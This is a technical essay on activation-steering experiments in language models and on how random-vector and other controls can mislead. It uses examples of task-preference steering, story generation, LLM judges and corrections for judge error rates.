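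Gilg and colleagues chose layer 23 for steering using 50 pairs of tasks, then measured the effect on 150 separately drawn pairs. They ran every pair in both orders and steered each task in turn, adding the vector to its tokens and subtracting it from the other task's. As the steering strength increased from −6% to +6% of the average activation norm, the share of runs in which the model chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The vector worked about as well on pairs of one harmful and one harmless task.

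The team chose the 6% range after seeing the results for the 150 pairs, whereas the 50-pair sweep had stopped at 5%. The two sets also share two pairs, and 38 of the 150 contain a task from the sweep. None of this undermines the result. In a comparison with another model, the team put Gemma's swing from negative to positive steering at 0.94, so the late extension can't have added much.

#### What "no effect" can mean here

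The random direction is harder to interpret than the preference vector because of how the measure pools the runs. For example, the model chooses the poem over the invoices in 88% of their unsteered runs. It chooses the steered task 88% of the time in the half of the runs where that task is the poem and 12% of the time in the half where it is the invoices, so the pooled share is 50%.

If a random vector halves the model's sharpness, the two figures become 73% and 27%, and the pooled share is still 50%. The pooled share would also be 50% if the vector disrupted the comparison so badly that the model chose at random. A new bias towards slot A would cancel too, because each task is steered in each slot in turn.

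For the preference vector, this is a strength of the design. A disturbance unrelated to which task gets the plus sign can't move the measure, so it can't have produced the swing. But if the team measured the random direction in the same way, it could have reversed a quarter of the model's choices and still shown "no effect".

The control counts against one mechanism described earlier, because this random direction didn't make a task stand out in a way that attracted or repelled the model.

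Testing more random directions would help only if the researcher looks at the spread of their effects. A random draw is as likely to produce a vector as its negative. If a vector makes the model more likely to choose the steered task, its negative makes that choice less likely by the same amount. The average rate of choosing the steered task over many draws should therefore be close to 50%, even if each vector moves the choice strongly.

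#### Steering only one task

Steering only one of the two tasks roughly halved the swing, to 0.50. When both tasks were harmless, nearly all of the swing came from negative steering, which could make the model avoid a task completely, while positive steering gave only a small boost.

They suggest that the model already values most everyday tasks highly, so steering can add little. Damage could produce the same lopsided pattern. Suppose the preference vector moves a task's log-odds by 3 in either direction, and any vector of that size also lowers them by 2 because it garbles the model's reading of the text. Positive steering would then raise the log-odds by 1, while negative steering would lower them by 5. The random control for the two-task experiment can't test for this, because much of the damage would cancel when both tasks receive a vector of the same length. Adding a random vector to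 only one task's tokens could test for it, since damage should lower that task's share as well.

The results with personas favour the team's explanation. When the prompt told Gemma to play a cruel character who hates constructive work, and both tasks in a pair were harmless, positive steering on one task raised its share of choices above 0.7. That makes sense if the character started with a low opinion of both tasks. If steering worked by damaging the text, its effect should not depend on the persona.

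#### Controls that change something other than the direction

The personas also test a rival explanation, that the vector makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. If so, positive steering should push the cruel character towards the harmful task, whichever task receives the vector. Instead, the character's choice followed the steered task across almost the full range, even when that task was the harmless one. Averaged over six personas, the share of choices going to the steered task went from about 0.05 to about 0.95.

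In a further experiment, Gilg and colleagues applied the same vector in a different place. They wrote nine long business prompts that each contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and a twin of each prompt that replaced the problem with a routine detail. Without steering, the model never raised an ethical concern about the twins. When the researchers applied negative steering to the routine detail, at 5% of the norm, the model raised one in 49% of runs. When they instead steered a neutral passage of similar length elsewhere in the same prompt, the rate was 2%.

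This control tests whether it matters where the vector is added, whereas a random direction tests whether it matters which vector is added. A preference experiment could easily include it, for example by adding the poem vector to the sentence that explains the reply format. If the poem's share moved as much as before, the vector wouldn't be acting on the model's evaluation of the poem.

The most useful missing control may be a truth vector, a direction built from true and false statements. The preference probe was trained only on choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a single axis in Qwen2.5-14B that controls judgments of value, sentiment and truth. So the preference vector might encode something broader than a liking for tasks, such as approval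 or agreement. Adding the truth vector to one task and subtracting it from the other would test this in a way that more random directions could not.

### Smaller effects with the same method

An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported a much weaker effect. It used 300 pairs on which the unsteered model was undecided, choosing Task A in 20% to 80% of runs. Steering at 3% of the norm shifted the share of Task A choices by about 17 percentage points. A random vector shifted it by −0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

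The average of −0.8 isn't very informative, for the reason given above, but the standard deviation of 2.3 is useful. If it describes how much the random vector's effect varied between conditions, a shift of 17 points is more than seven standard deviations from the average. But the write-up describes the control as one random unit vector, so the standard deviation probably doesn't cover the variation between random directions.

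The change of layer may account for much of the growth from 17 to 98 points. The earlier vector came from a probe at layer 31, where it predicted utilities best. Gilg and colleagues later steered at 20 depths and found that the effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26, peaked at 23 and collapsed above 35. The steering strength used for the headline figure also doubled, from 3% to 6% of the norm. A control's result depends on layer and strength too. An irrelevant vector will probably do little at a layer where even the intended one does little, so a null result there doesn't show what an irrelevant vector would do at layer 23.

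In the same write-up, the model also rated single tasks. Steering on the task's own tokens had no noticeable effect on the ratings. Steering at the token where the model's turn begins clearly moved them in two of three answer formats, from mostly "bad" to somewhere between "neutral" and "good". Ratings lack the protection of the pairwise design because there is no second task to steer in the opposite direction. A vector that merely made the model unsure could move a rating from "bad" to "neutral" but could hardly move it on to "good", so movement beyond "neutral" is better evidence than movement up to it. Steering with a random direction at the same token would show how much of the movement up to "neutral" to discount.

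#### A larger model that barely responded

Gilg and colleagues also ran a pilot on Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted this model's preferences even better, with a correlation of 0.95 at the best layer, but steering hardly worked. At 5% of the norm, the swing between negative and positive steering ranged from −0.05 to 0.06 across six layers. The model refused tasks in 12% to 20% of runs, three to four times the usual rate for Gemma.

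To test whether the steering was too weak for Qwen, the team raised its strength at the best layer up to 200% of the norm. The swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17, with no clear trend. They note that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and that adding a single vector tends to work less well on such models.

With ten pairs, the pilot can't distinguish a small effect from none. The small swing at 200% doesn't mean that Qwen's choices were undisturbed, because a model that had stopped comparing the tasks would also show a swing near zero. Adding a vector twice as long as the activation ought to disrupt almost anything. To find out whether it did, one would have to check how often the steered model still made the choice it made without steering.

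### Removing a random direction

Gilg and colleagues did test random directions in another experiment on Gemma, and these had a clear effect. They removed the preference direction from the activations of every token, at one or more layers, and had the model choose again. They ran each pair three times and counted the most common answer as the model's choice. They then measured the share of pairs on which this choice matched the unmodified model's. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with five isotropic random directions.

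Removing the preference direction left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23, where adding it had worked best. Removing a random direction left fewer unchanged, between 75% and 96% (the figure caption gives 97% as the upper end). The 75% result would be expected if half of the pairs kept their old choice and a coin toss decided the other half.

Chance differences between runs can't explain this loss. They can account for about two points of it at most, because the runs without the preference direction had the same kind of noise and still agreed with the original choices on at least 98% of pairs. By comparison, a model that picks its favourite with probability 0.9 would give the same majority of three in two separate sets of runs about 95% of the time.

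#### Two explanations from the team

Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the model's choice depends on many directions, so it can survive the loss of any one of them, while removing a random direction may disrupt several that the model is using. They also give a weaker explanation, that removing any one of the 5,376 directions is too small a change to matter.

The weaker reading fits the results for the preference direction but not those for the controls. Each control also removed a single direction, chosen at random, and some of these removals changed up to a quarter of the choices.

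The first explanation has some support, since other directions also track the model's preferences. A new probe trained without the preference direction did almost as well on tasks of the same kinds, but much worse on topics outside its training data. The remaining directions may therefore reflect which topics the model prefers, and being able to read them with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses them.

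It is still odd that a random direction matters more than the preference direction. As calculated earlier, a random direction typically accounts for only about 1.4% of an activation's length. The preference direction may account for even less, because a probe's weights depend on what helps predict utilities, and the activations needn't be large along that direction. If so, removing it would change the activations very little, and the result would reflect the size of the change more than its meaning.

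The average length of the removed part across tokens would settle this, and calculating it takes little compute. Five is also a small number of controls, since the preference direction would be the least disruptive of the six one time in six by chance.

#### The same disturbance, measured in two ways

Adding a random direction had no measured effect on Gemma, but removing one changed up to a quarter of its choices. These results are compatible because the experiments use different measures. The adding experiment counts how often the model chooses the steered task, so switches toward and away from that task cancel out. The removal experiment counts how often the model repeats its earlier choice, so every switch lowers the count.

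Suppose a vector makes the model switch to the other task in 20 of 100 pairs, regardless of which task is steered. About ten switches go towards the steered task and ten away from it. From these same choices, the adding experiment would show no net change and the removal experiment would show 80% agreement.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the interventions also differ. The removal affected every token, including the format instruction and the words "Task A" and "Task B", whereas the random addition affected only the two task descriptions. The addition was also larger at each token it affected, up to 6% of the average norm. Calculating the agreement between the saved choices from the addition experiment and the unsteered choices would show how much of the contradiction remains.

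### Pasting in activations from unrelated tasks

In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations. They ran the model on a pair of tasks in one order and saved its activations at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. They then ran the same pair in the other order and pasted in the saved activations at that token. If the model preferred the task in slot A of the second run, the pasted activations came from a run with that task in slot B.

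Pasting at all layers at once flipped the model's choice in 57% of 9,611 orderings. With pasting at one layer at a time, the effect was near zero up to layer 24, stayed above half between layers 28 and 34, and was almost gone at layer 35. The team tentatively concludes that the model's choice is mostly fixed by the time it reaches this token, and that later layers read the choice from there.

They tested what that stored choice contains in a smaller experiment with 200 orderings, where the ordinary procedure flipped about 84% of the choices. Renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 reduced this to about 75%. They then replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, so the pasted activations came from a choice between tasks that were no longer in the prompt. The model still flipped its choice in about 31% of cases.

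That 31% is analogous to a general disturbance effect. More than a third of the original 84% remains even though the pasted activations are unrelated to the tasks in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues interpret it as a signal about position, roughly "take whatever is in this slot", and the small effect of new labels is consistent with that.

Some of the 31% could also be due to disruption, since activations from one prompt may not suit another. To separate disruption from the effect of position information, the researcher could take activations from unrelated tasks where the model had chosen the same slot as in the receiving run. Position information would then not change the choice, so any remaining flips would come from disruption.

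This kind of result is easy to miss in experiments that add a vector to the whole prompt. If the vector changes the activations at the end-of-turn token, it may alter the choice of slot directly, without changing how the model evaluates either task. Steering only the task descriptions, as in the main experiment, makes this direct effect less likely.

### A random direction that changed the stories

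Jung and colleagues studied what language models write. They prompted the judged system, OLMo-3.1-32B, with "Write a long story". A separate judge, GPT-6 Sol, then listed the main events in each story and marked those that changed a relationship between characters, which the researchers call social events. The judge wasn't told which stories came from a steered model. About 40% of the events in unsteered stories were social.

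Their vector came from a probe that predicts whether the next event will be social. They added it at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model wrote, with a positive or a negative sign, at six strengths. The control was one random direction, perpendicular to the tested vector and equally long. They generated 100 stories in each condition, using the same random seeds. The table gives the change in the average share of social events compared with no steering, in percentage points. For the four lowest strengths, the random direction's effect is calculated by subtracting the comparisons the paper reports.

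| Strength | Random direction | Towards social events | Away from social events | Average of the two signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| 2 | −1.9 | +1.6 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −2.8 | +5.9 | −5.6 | +0.1 |
| 8 | −3.1 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −5.0 |
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −3.6 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −3.3 |

The random direction's effect grows with strength, as expected if the disturbance is real. Its 95% interval is −11.2 to −1.9 points at strength 16 and −12.9 to −2.7 at strength 32. The tested vector's effect is still well separated from the random one in both directions, so the results still support the claim that the vector changes how social the stories are.

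Subtracting the effect of the random control direction, however, reverses which way of steering works better at strength 16. Before the subtraction, steering away from social events seems to have the larger effect, at 24 points against 17 for steering towards them. Afterwards, steering towards them has an effect of 24 points and steering away has one of 18. The random direction alone produced a fall more than a quarter as large as the apparent fall from steering away.

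At strength 8, whether the effect is statistically significant depends on the baseline. The rise is 3.6 points over no steering, which is not significant, but 6.7 points over the random direction, which is clearly significant. A control that moves the measure one way makes it easier to show an effect the other way, which is a good reason not to rely on a single random vector.

#### Disturbance or an accident of the draw

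The 6.6-point drop may not be the result of a general disturbance. Jung and colleagues only added their random vector and never subtracted it. Subtracting it should also lower the share if the vector is a general disturbance, but would raise the share if the vector accidentally overlaps with a direction that affects the verdicts. Making the random vector perpendicular to the tested vector rules out overlap with that vector but not with others. Running another hundred stories at each strength with the sign reversed would have answered the question.

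The tested vector offers a partial substitute because it was run with both signs. If the intended effect and the disturbance add up, averaging over the signs cancels the intended effect and leaves the disturbance, which is shown in the last column of the table. At the two highest strengths, the disturbance is between 3 and 4 points, about half the random direction's effect. This suggests that part of the random vector's effect was specific to that vector. However, the uncertainty is large, and the effects may not be additive. A share of 40% has less room to fall than to rise, so the fall at strength 32 may understate the vector's influence.

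The intervals don't help with this question, because they leave out the variation between random directions. Jung and colleagues call their single direction a limited control.

The random vector apparently had its effect by nudging the model towards slightly different stories that still read well enough, not by breaking the text. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, the judge flagged no story under random steering as degenerate and found events in all of them. Checking replies for coherence, as most steering studies do, wouldn't have revealed the effect.

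The tested vector also had side effects. At strength 16, steering towards social events reduced events inside a character's mind by 7 points and events in the outside world by 10. One event can belong to several categories, so more social events need not mean fewer of the other kinds.

### When only the tested vector breaks the model

The same pilot included Gemma-4-31B, where the control failed in the opposite way. At strength 8, the share of social events fell by 12 points when the vector pointed towards them and by 14 when it pointed away. The judge called 22 of the 30 stories degenerate in the first case and 29 in the second. At strength 16, all 60 stories were degenerate and none contained an event. Jung and colleagues counted such stories as zero, so steering in either direction lowered the share by 23.67 points, the average for the unsteered stories.

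Random steering vectors of the same lengths produced no stories that were degenerate or without events. A random vector of equal length therefore did not show how much damage the tested vector did. Luo and colleagues recommend matching the disruption instead of the length, which would have been a better test but would have required a much longer random vector.

If the team had tried only the negative sign at strength 16, hoping to make stories less social, and had looked only at the scores, they would have seen a 24-point fall in the intended direction. A random control of the same length would have left the stories intact. By the usual standards, that would have been a clean result. Running the vector with the opposite sign reveals the problem, and so does reading three of the stories.

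Jung and colleagues chose OLMo for the main experiment because Gemma failed. That choice was sensible, but it means the successful model had already been selected. All 30 of OLMo's pilot seeds are also among the 100 in the main experiment, so the larger run isn't an independent replication of the pilot.

### What could explain the split

| Experiment | Irrelevant intervention | Where it acts | What the researchers count | Effect |
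|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues, adding | One random direction, with opposite signs on the two tasks | Task descriptions | Choices of the steered task | None |
| *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* | The same, at 3% of the norm | Task descriptions | Choices of Task A | −0.8 points |
| Gilg and colleagues, removing | Five random directions, one at a time | Every token | Agreement with the original choice | 4% to 25% of choices changed |
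| Gilg and colleagues, pasting | Activations from unrelated tasks | End-of-turn token | Flipped choices | About 31% flipped |
| Jung and colleagues | One random direction, positive sign only | Last prompt token and every token written | Share of social events | −6.6 and −7.8 points |

The choice of measure seems the most likely explanation for why a random direction did nothing in two of the experiments. Both add the vector to one task and subtract it from the other, which largely cancels changes unrelated to the contrast between the tasks. The other three measures don't cancel these changes.

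Where the vector acts, and for how long, could also matter. In the story experiment, it acted on around 1,200 tokens per story, and each slightly altered sentence became part of the text the model continued from, so a small effect can add up. In the choice experiment, the vector acted only while the model read two task descriptions, and the model began its answer soon afterwards.

The same shift also changes some measures more than others. A drop of half a unit in log-odds takes a share from 0.98 to 0.97, but from 0.40 to 0.29. Most of Gemma's choices seem to have been firm, judging by how rarely they changed when the preference direction was missing. But the earlier write-up picked pairs on which the model was undecided, and the random vector still moved the average by less than a point. So firm choices can't be the main reason for the null results, unless the shifts on different pairs cancelled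 each other out.

Steering strengths are almost impossible to compare across papers and models. Gilg and colleagues state strength as a share of the activation norm, while Jung and colleagues use multiples of the standard deviation of activations along their vector. On Jung and colleagues' scale, a strength of 16 meant a vector of length 27 in OLMo and 0.7 in Gemma-4-31B, yet it was the shorter vector that destroyed the stories.

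These experiments differ in several respects at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. One experiment on Gemma-3-27B could begin to separate them. A researcher would add 20 random directions at 6% of the norm, once to the task descriptions only and once to every token. From the same runs, they could calculate both the pooled share of choices for the steered task and the agreement with the unsteered choices. If steering only the task descriptions lowers agreement, the null result came from the measure. If agreement drops only when every token is steered, the results differ because of where the vectors were added.

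## Experiments that disturb the judge itself

When a researcher steers only the judge, the answers it reads stay the same, so any shift in the verdict comes from the judging. Two studies from 2026 did this with random vectors as controls, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, the random vectors hardly moved the scores, while in the other they lowered the ratings in every run.

### A vector built from unfair scores

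In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu and colleagues had judges score single answers from 1 to 10. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added irrelevant cues, such as a note that only 19% of earlier reviewers had thought highly of the response. The note left the answer unchanged, and student raters found the two versions equally good. Notes of this kind lowered the average score given by Llama-3.1-8B, the small, old model used for the steering results, from 5.84 to 4.28.

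They turned such drops into a vector in four steps:

1. Score every answer with and without the cue, and keep the pairs where the score fell by at least two points.
2. Record the judge's activations at the last token before the score.
3. Subtract the activations for the clean version from those for the biased one.
4. Find the direction along which these differences vary most, and scale it to length 1.

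Another version trains a classifier to separate clean from biased activations and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. For cues that raise scores, the first step keeps only the pairs where the score rose.

Adding the vector while the judge read answers without the cue moved the scores as if the cue were there. Subtracting it while the judge read answers that contained the cue eliminated 52% to 62% of the shift for three types of cue, and 45% to 54% on pairs not used to build the vector. Having a model rewrite the answers in neutral terms eliminated only 9% to 15%.

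#### What random vectors did to the scores

The main measure is the Wasserstein distance between the scores with and without the vector. To calculate it, sort both lists of scores and average the gaps between scores of the same rank:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| s_{(i)} - s'_{(i)} \right|$$

If three answers go from scores of 4, 6 and 8 to 3, 5 and 7, the distance is 1. If the first and last answers swap scores instead, the distance is 0, because the sorted scores are unchanged. Since the distance doesn't detect this reshuffling, Xu and colleagues also use the rank correlation between the old and new scores.

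The paper tested five random vectors in each of six cases, applying them at the same layer and with the same length as the bias vector. The bias vectors moved the scores by 0.85 to 3.43 points and the random ones by 0.14 to 0.31 on average, a ratio of 5.9 to 11.1. Only one of the six ratios is above ten, though the paper describes the difference as an order of magnitude. Compared with the strongest of the five random vectors, the ratio is 3.4 to 7.0. Five random vectors are few for any single case, but the bias vector had a larger effect than all five in every case, which is hard to attribute to chance.

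The rank correlation stayed at 0.95 or above with random vectors and fell to between 0.58 and 0.81 with bias vectors. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection rule raises each bias vector's strength until it is about to break a limit on reshuffling or invalid outputs. That builds in some loss of rank order, and the random vectors went through no such search. Part of the loss may also come from scores crowding at the bottom of the scale. The strongest vector moved the scores by 3.43 points, which would put the average near 2.3 if the whole shift was downwards.

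Random vectors also affected the scores somewhat. A distance of 0.31 means that individual answers' scores changed by at least 0.31 points on average. If each changed score moved by one point, at least 31 answers in 100 got a new score. For comparison, putting "GPT-2:" in front of an answer, one of the biases under study, lowered the average score by 0.38 points.

#### Bias, or just a lower number?

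Five of the six controlled cases add the vector at layer 31 of a 32-layer model, and the sixth adds it at layer 30. By then the model has nearly finished computing which number to print. The vector comes only from pairs where the score changed by two points or more, so it may partly encode "print a lower number" and have little to do with what reviewers thought. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that isotropic random vectors can't test this.

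Their mismatched vectors, built for other types of bias, are a better test. These moved the scores by 0.51 to 1.38 points, which is 2.8 to 4.5 times as much as random vectors did and about 40% to 45% as much as the matching vector did. If the vectors only encoded a lower number, the mismatched ones should have moved the scores as much as the matching one, so more than half of the effect seems specific to the type of bias. The rest may well be a general push towards low scores, since all four vectors in this test came from cues that lower scores.

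A vector built without any cue would be a more direct control. The researcher could average the activations for clean answers that scored 4, subtract the average for clean answers that scored 6, and add the difference at the same layer. Any shift this produces can be explained without assuming a bias.

### The part of the model that judges

Judges can also change their verdict when only the answer format changes. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. This is a mild contradiction at most, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

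To find where the mismatch arises, they traced which parts of a model carry a judgment. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The team gave the model a good text and a bad one of equal length and compared the expected ratings:

$$EV = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

A model that gives ratings 4 and 5 a probability of one half each has an expected rating of 4.5. The team estimated how much of the gap in expected rating passes through each connection between two parts of the model. They multiplied the change in the first part's output by how strongly the rating responds to a small change at the second part. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on one of the tasks. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections to their values for the good text recovered nearly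 all of the gap.

They traced each task once with a 1-to-5 rating and once with a categorical answer such as yes or no. They call the connections that appear in both traces the Latent Evaluator. The others belong to Task Formatters, mostly late attention heads that turn the judgment into an answer token. When Gemma-3-12B judged grammar, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed were shared, 9 were used only for the rating and 5 only for the yes/no answer.

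Switching off the evaluator destroyed the model's ability to judge. In four of the five models, it harmed factual knowledge less than switching off an equally large random set of parts, on every test but one. In the fifth, Gemma-3-12B, the score on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, but only to 56% after random removals, so disturbing this judge may also disturb the knowledge it uses to judge.

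#### Why the format changes the verdict

On this account, the evaluator computes one judgment for all formats, and the formatters sometimes translate it badly. To test this, Feldhus and colleagues saved the evaluator's activations while the model rated a good text, then pasted them in while the model answered a yes/no question about a bad one. If the evaluator holds the judgment, the answer should flip from "No" to "Yes".

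In Qwen2.5-7B, the verdict flipped in at least 99% of pairs on four of the five tasks. Verdicts flipped much less often overall in the other models. Gemma-3-27B flipped 97% of its verdicts on sentence similarity but under 1% on logical entailment, where the judge chooses among three labels. Only 7 of 24 combinations of model and task had a flip rate above one half, and five of those came from Qwen2.5-7B.

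The team attributes the failures to formatters that reject the pasted pattern. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations may instead depend on the format in those cases, which would undermine the claim of a shared judgment. Their steering results support the first explanation, because a single direction could still move ratings where pasting the whole pattern failed. Other results suggest that the printed answer loses information. Llama-3.1-8B's printed similarity ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, while a probe trained on human ratings reached 0.89 from the activations. However, the printed ratings did slightly better than the probe on restaurant and shop reviews, where people had used the same 1-to-5 scale.

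#### Random vectors that lowered every rating

To steer the evaluator, Feldhus and colleagues calculated the average difference between high-rated and low-rated texts at each site in the model, then added twice that difference at every site. They calculated these vectors on one task and applied them to another. As a control, they used ten separate sets of random vectors, each vector the same length as the one it replaced. All results are for Gemma-3-12B.

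| Vectors from → task | No steering | Real vectors | Ten random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment → similarity | 3.44 | 4.61 | 1.80 to 2.21 |
| Grammar → entailment | 3.48 | 3.82 | 1.90 to 2.80 |

The random vectors lowered the average rating in all 20 runs. If they acted through accidental overlap with a relevant direction, the rating should have risen in about half of the runs, so the damage they do to the model must itself lower the ratings. Uncertainty alone can't explain the drop, because a model that gave all five ratings equal probability would average 3.0, and every random run ended below that.

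In this experiment, comparing against random vectors makes the real vectors look better. Grammar vectors raised entailment ratings by only 0.34 over no steering, but by 1.0 to 1.9 over the random sets. The larger estimate is right only if the real vectors do as much damage as the random ones, which nobody has measured. The same control would weaken the case for a vector meant to make the judge harsher, because almost any vector of this size would do that.

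### Nearly harmless in one experiment, harmful in the other

| | Xu and colleagues | Feldhus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| Where the vector acts | One layer, 30 or 31 of 32 | Every site in the evaluator |
| Strength | Length 18 to 76, with limits on invalid outputs and reshuffling | Twice the average difference at each site |
| Measure | Distance between printed scores, 1 to 10 | Average expected rating, 1 to 5 |
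| Effect of random vectors | 0.14 to 0.31 points, direction not given | 0.7 to 1.6 points down |

Random vectors moved the scores in Llama by 2% to 3% of the scale and the ratings in Gemma by 17% to 41%. The measures differ, but that difference can't explain a gap this large. The Wasserstein distance doesn't show the direction of a shift, but the average score can't move by more than that distance. The largest distance for any random draw in Llama was 0.49, so no draw lowered the average by more than half a point out of ten.

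The measures differ in what they reveal about broken output. Xu and colleagues count a score only if the judge prints a valid whole number, which the judge did at least 99% of the time under random vectors. Feldhus and colleagues calculate the expected rating from only the five rating tokens, so it always lies between 1 and 5, even if the model's most likely next token is a comma. Some of their random runs may therefore have come from a model that would no longer have given a rating.

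Depth is the most plausible reason for the gap. A vector added at layer 31 has almost no later computation to disturb, so it acts mainly through its direct contribution to the output. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 76 typically extends only about 1.2 (76/√4096) along the direction that separates a low score from a high one. A bias vector of the same length could have much of its length along that direction. In Gemma's evaluator, the vectors enter at several sites at once, including earlier layers, where later parts of the model can carry the disturbance forward.

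Another result from Feldhus and colleagues seems to support this. They trained a method to find a single dimension of one late attention head that carries the judgment, and changing that dimension moved the average rating by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Changing ten randomly chosen dimensions of the same head moved it by less than 0.01. So random interventions in the same model had either a large effect or almost no effect, depending on where they were applied. But the control multiplied the difference between the two texts along the chosen dimension, and a random dimension usually contains little of that difference, so the random intervention was probably much smaller as well as later in the model.

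Steering strength is harder to rule out. Xu and colleagues report the lengths of their vectors but not how these compare with the typical activation norm. Feldhus and colleagues scale theirs to differences between texts, and their fixed multiplier of 2 may have been too strong for Gemma.

Testing one model would be enough to separate the effect of depth from the effect of strength. The bias vector for reviewer notes, at a length of 5, moved the scores by 1.33 points at layer 7 of Llama, but the published random control doesn't cover that layer. Adding random vectors there and at layer 31, at equal fractions of the norm, would show whether their effect depends on depth.

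### Steering away self-preference

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers over those of other models. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tries to remove the unjustified part with steering vectors. One method takes the difference of averages between cases with and without the unwanted preference. The other searches directly for a vector that produces the desired verdict, and it worked about as well with far fewer examples.

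Three of the four vectors flipped 97% of the verdicts in which the judge had wrongly preferred its own answer. Fine-tuning flipped 49%, and a prompt that reminded the judge of the bias flipped none. These numbers cover only wrong verdicts, and with two options, every flip of a wrong verdict is a correction. A judge that chose at random would therefore correct half of them, about as many as fine-tuning did, and a judge that always chose the other model's answer would correct them all.

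The remaining results suggest that the difference-of-averages vectors mean something like "choose the other answer". They also flipped many verdicts in which the judge had rightly preferred its own answer. They flipped few verdicts classed as unbiased agreement, presumably those in which the judge had rightly chosen the other model's answer. *Breaking the Mirror* concludes that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear pattern.

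A judge might pick its own answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, 40 times correctly and 20 times incorrectly, and correctly pick the other answer in the remaining 40. Its verdict would then be correct 80 times. A vector that makes it always pick the other answer would eliminate its unjustified preference for its own answers, but reduce its correct verdicts from 80 to 60.

Prompting and fine-tuning are sensible alternatives to steering for fixing a judge, but they don't show what an irrelevant vector would do. A random vector that only made the judge less certain could hardly flip 97% of verdicts, but one that pushed it towards one slot could, if the judge's own answer were always in the other. Testing a set of random vectors with the answers in both orders would cover both possibilities.

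*CogBias* (2026) gives reason for caution, although it did not study judging. It steered models to reduce cognitive biases in their answers and compared each learned direction with 100 random ones of equal length. The effects of the learned and random directions were not statistically distinguishable in any of the eight combinations of direction and model. In the case with the largest gap, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.116 and the random ones by 0.087, three quarters as much. With 50 test items for each type of bias, the study could have missed a modest effect specific to the learned direction. Still, a general disturbance can easily lower a bias score, because a misleading cue no longer affects the answer if the disturbance stops the model from processing it.

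### When one model is both judge and judged system

If a steered model both writes and grades answers, a researcher can separate the effects of steering on the two roles by having an unsteered copy grade the same answers. Suppose the unsteered copy prefers the steered answers to ordinary ones in 40% of comparisons, and the steered copy prefers them in 55%. The 15-point difference comes from the judging, because both copies read the same answers. Adding random vectors to the judge alone then shows how much of that difference steering in an arbitrary direction would cause.

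When a model states its own preference, it produces no text for a separate judge to assess. If it rates tasks one at a time, a lower rating for the poem may only mean that the vector damaged the model's ability to evaluate, as the random vectors did in Gemma. Having the model choose between two tasks is safer, because damage that affects both equally cancels out.

A rise in ratings can also mislead, because the model seems to use the same evaluator for many kinds of judgment. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors built from grammatical and ungrammatical sentences raised the model's average rating of the helpfulness of some chatbot answers to 4.99 out of 5. If a vector built from enthusiastic texts makes a model rate the lighthouse poem higher, it may have made the model like poems more, or approve of whatever it is asked to rate. A grammar vector of the same length, added at the same place, would be a strict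 control that is easy to run. Another would be to ask the steered model to rate something it has no reason to like more, such as a sentence with a missing verb.

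## Checking that the judge errs equally in every condition

When a researcher steers only the judged system, a shift in the verdicts can still come from the judge. The judge may make different mistakes on steered text than on ordinary text, which would change the measured rate even if the replies were the same in the respect being judged.

Researchers often validate a judge by comparing it with people on a sample of ordinary replies and giving one agreement figure. That figure combines two kinds of error. Suppose a judge reads replies to the lighthouse task and decides whether each one sounds enthusiastic. Its sensitivity is the share of enthusiastic replies that it labels enthusiastic. Its specificity is the share of the other replies that it labels not enthusiastic. If θ is the true rate of enthusiasm, the judge reports the rate

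$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

The first term counts the enthusiastic replies that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

### An effect from nothing

Suppose 60% of the replies are enthusiastic both with and without steering. On unsteered replies, the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, so it labels 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of them enthusiastic. Steering makes the wording slightly odd, and the judge now misses more of the enthusiastic replies but raises fewer false alarms. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, it labels 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50% of the steered replies enthusiastic. The measured rate drops by 8 percentage points, although the true rate is still 60%.

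Few people would notice the problem from the agreement figures, since the judge agrees with people on 90% of the unsteered replies and 86% of the steered ones. Agreement could even be the same in both conditions. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.825 on the steered replies, agreement there would also be 90%, but the judged rate would be 0.64, a rise of 6 points with no real change behind it.

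Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the unsteered replies this is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60, and for the steered ones 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. The effect disappears.

The false effect disappears only because the correction uses each condition's own error rates. If the researcher measured error rates on unsteered text alone and applied them to both conditions, the corrected steered rate would be 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. The false effect would then grow from 8 points to 10, so this correction would be worse than none.

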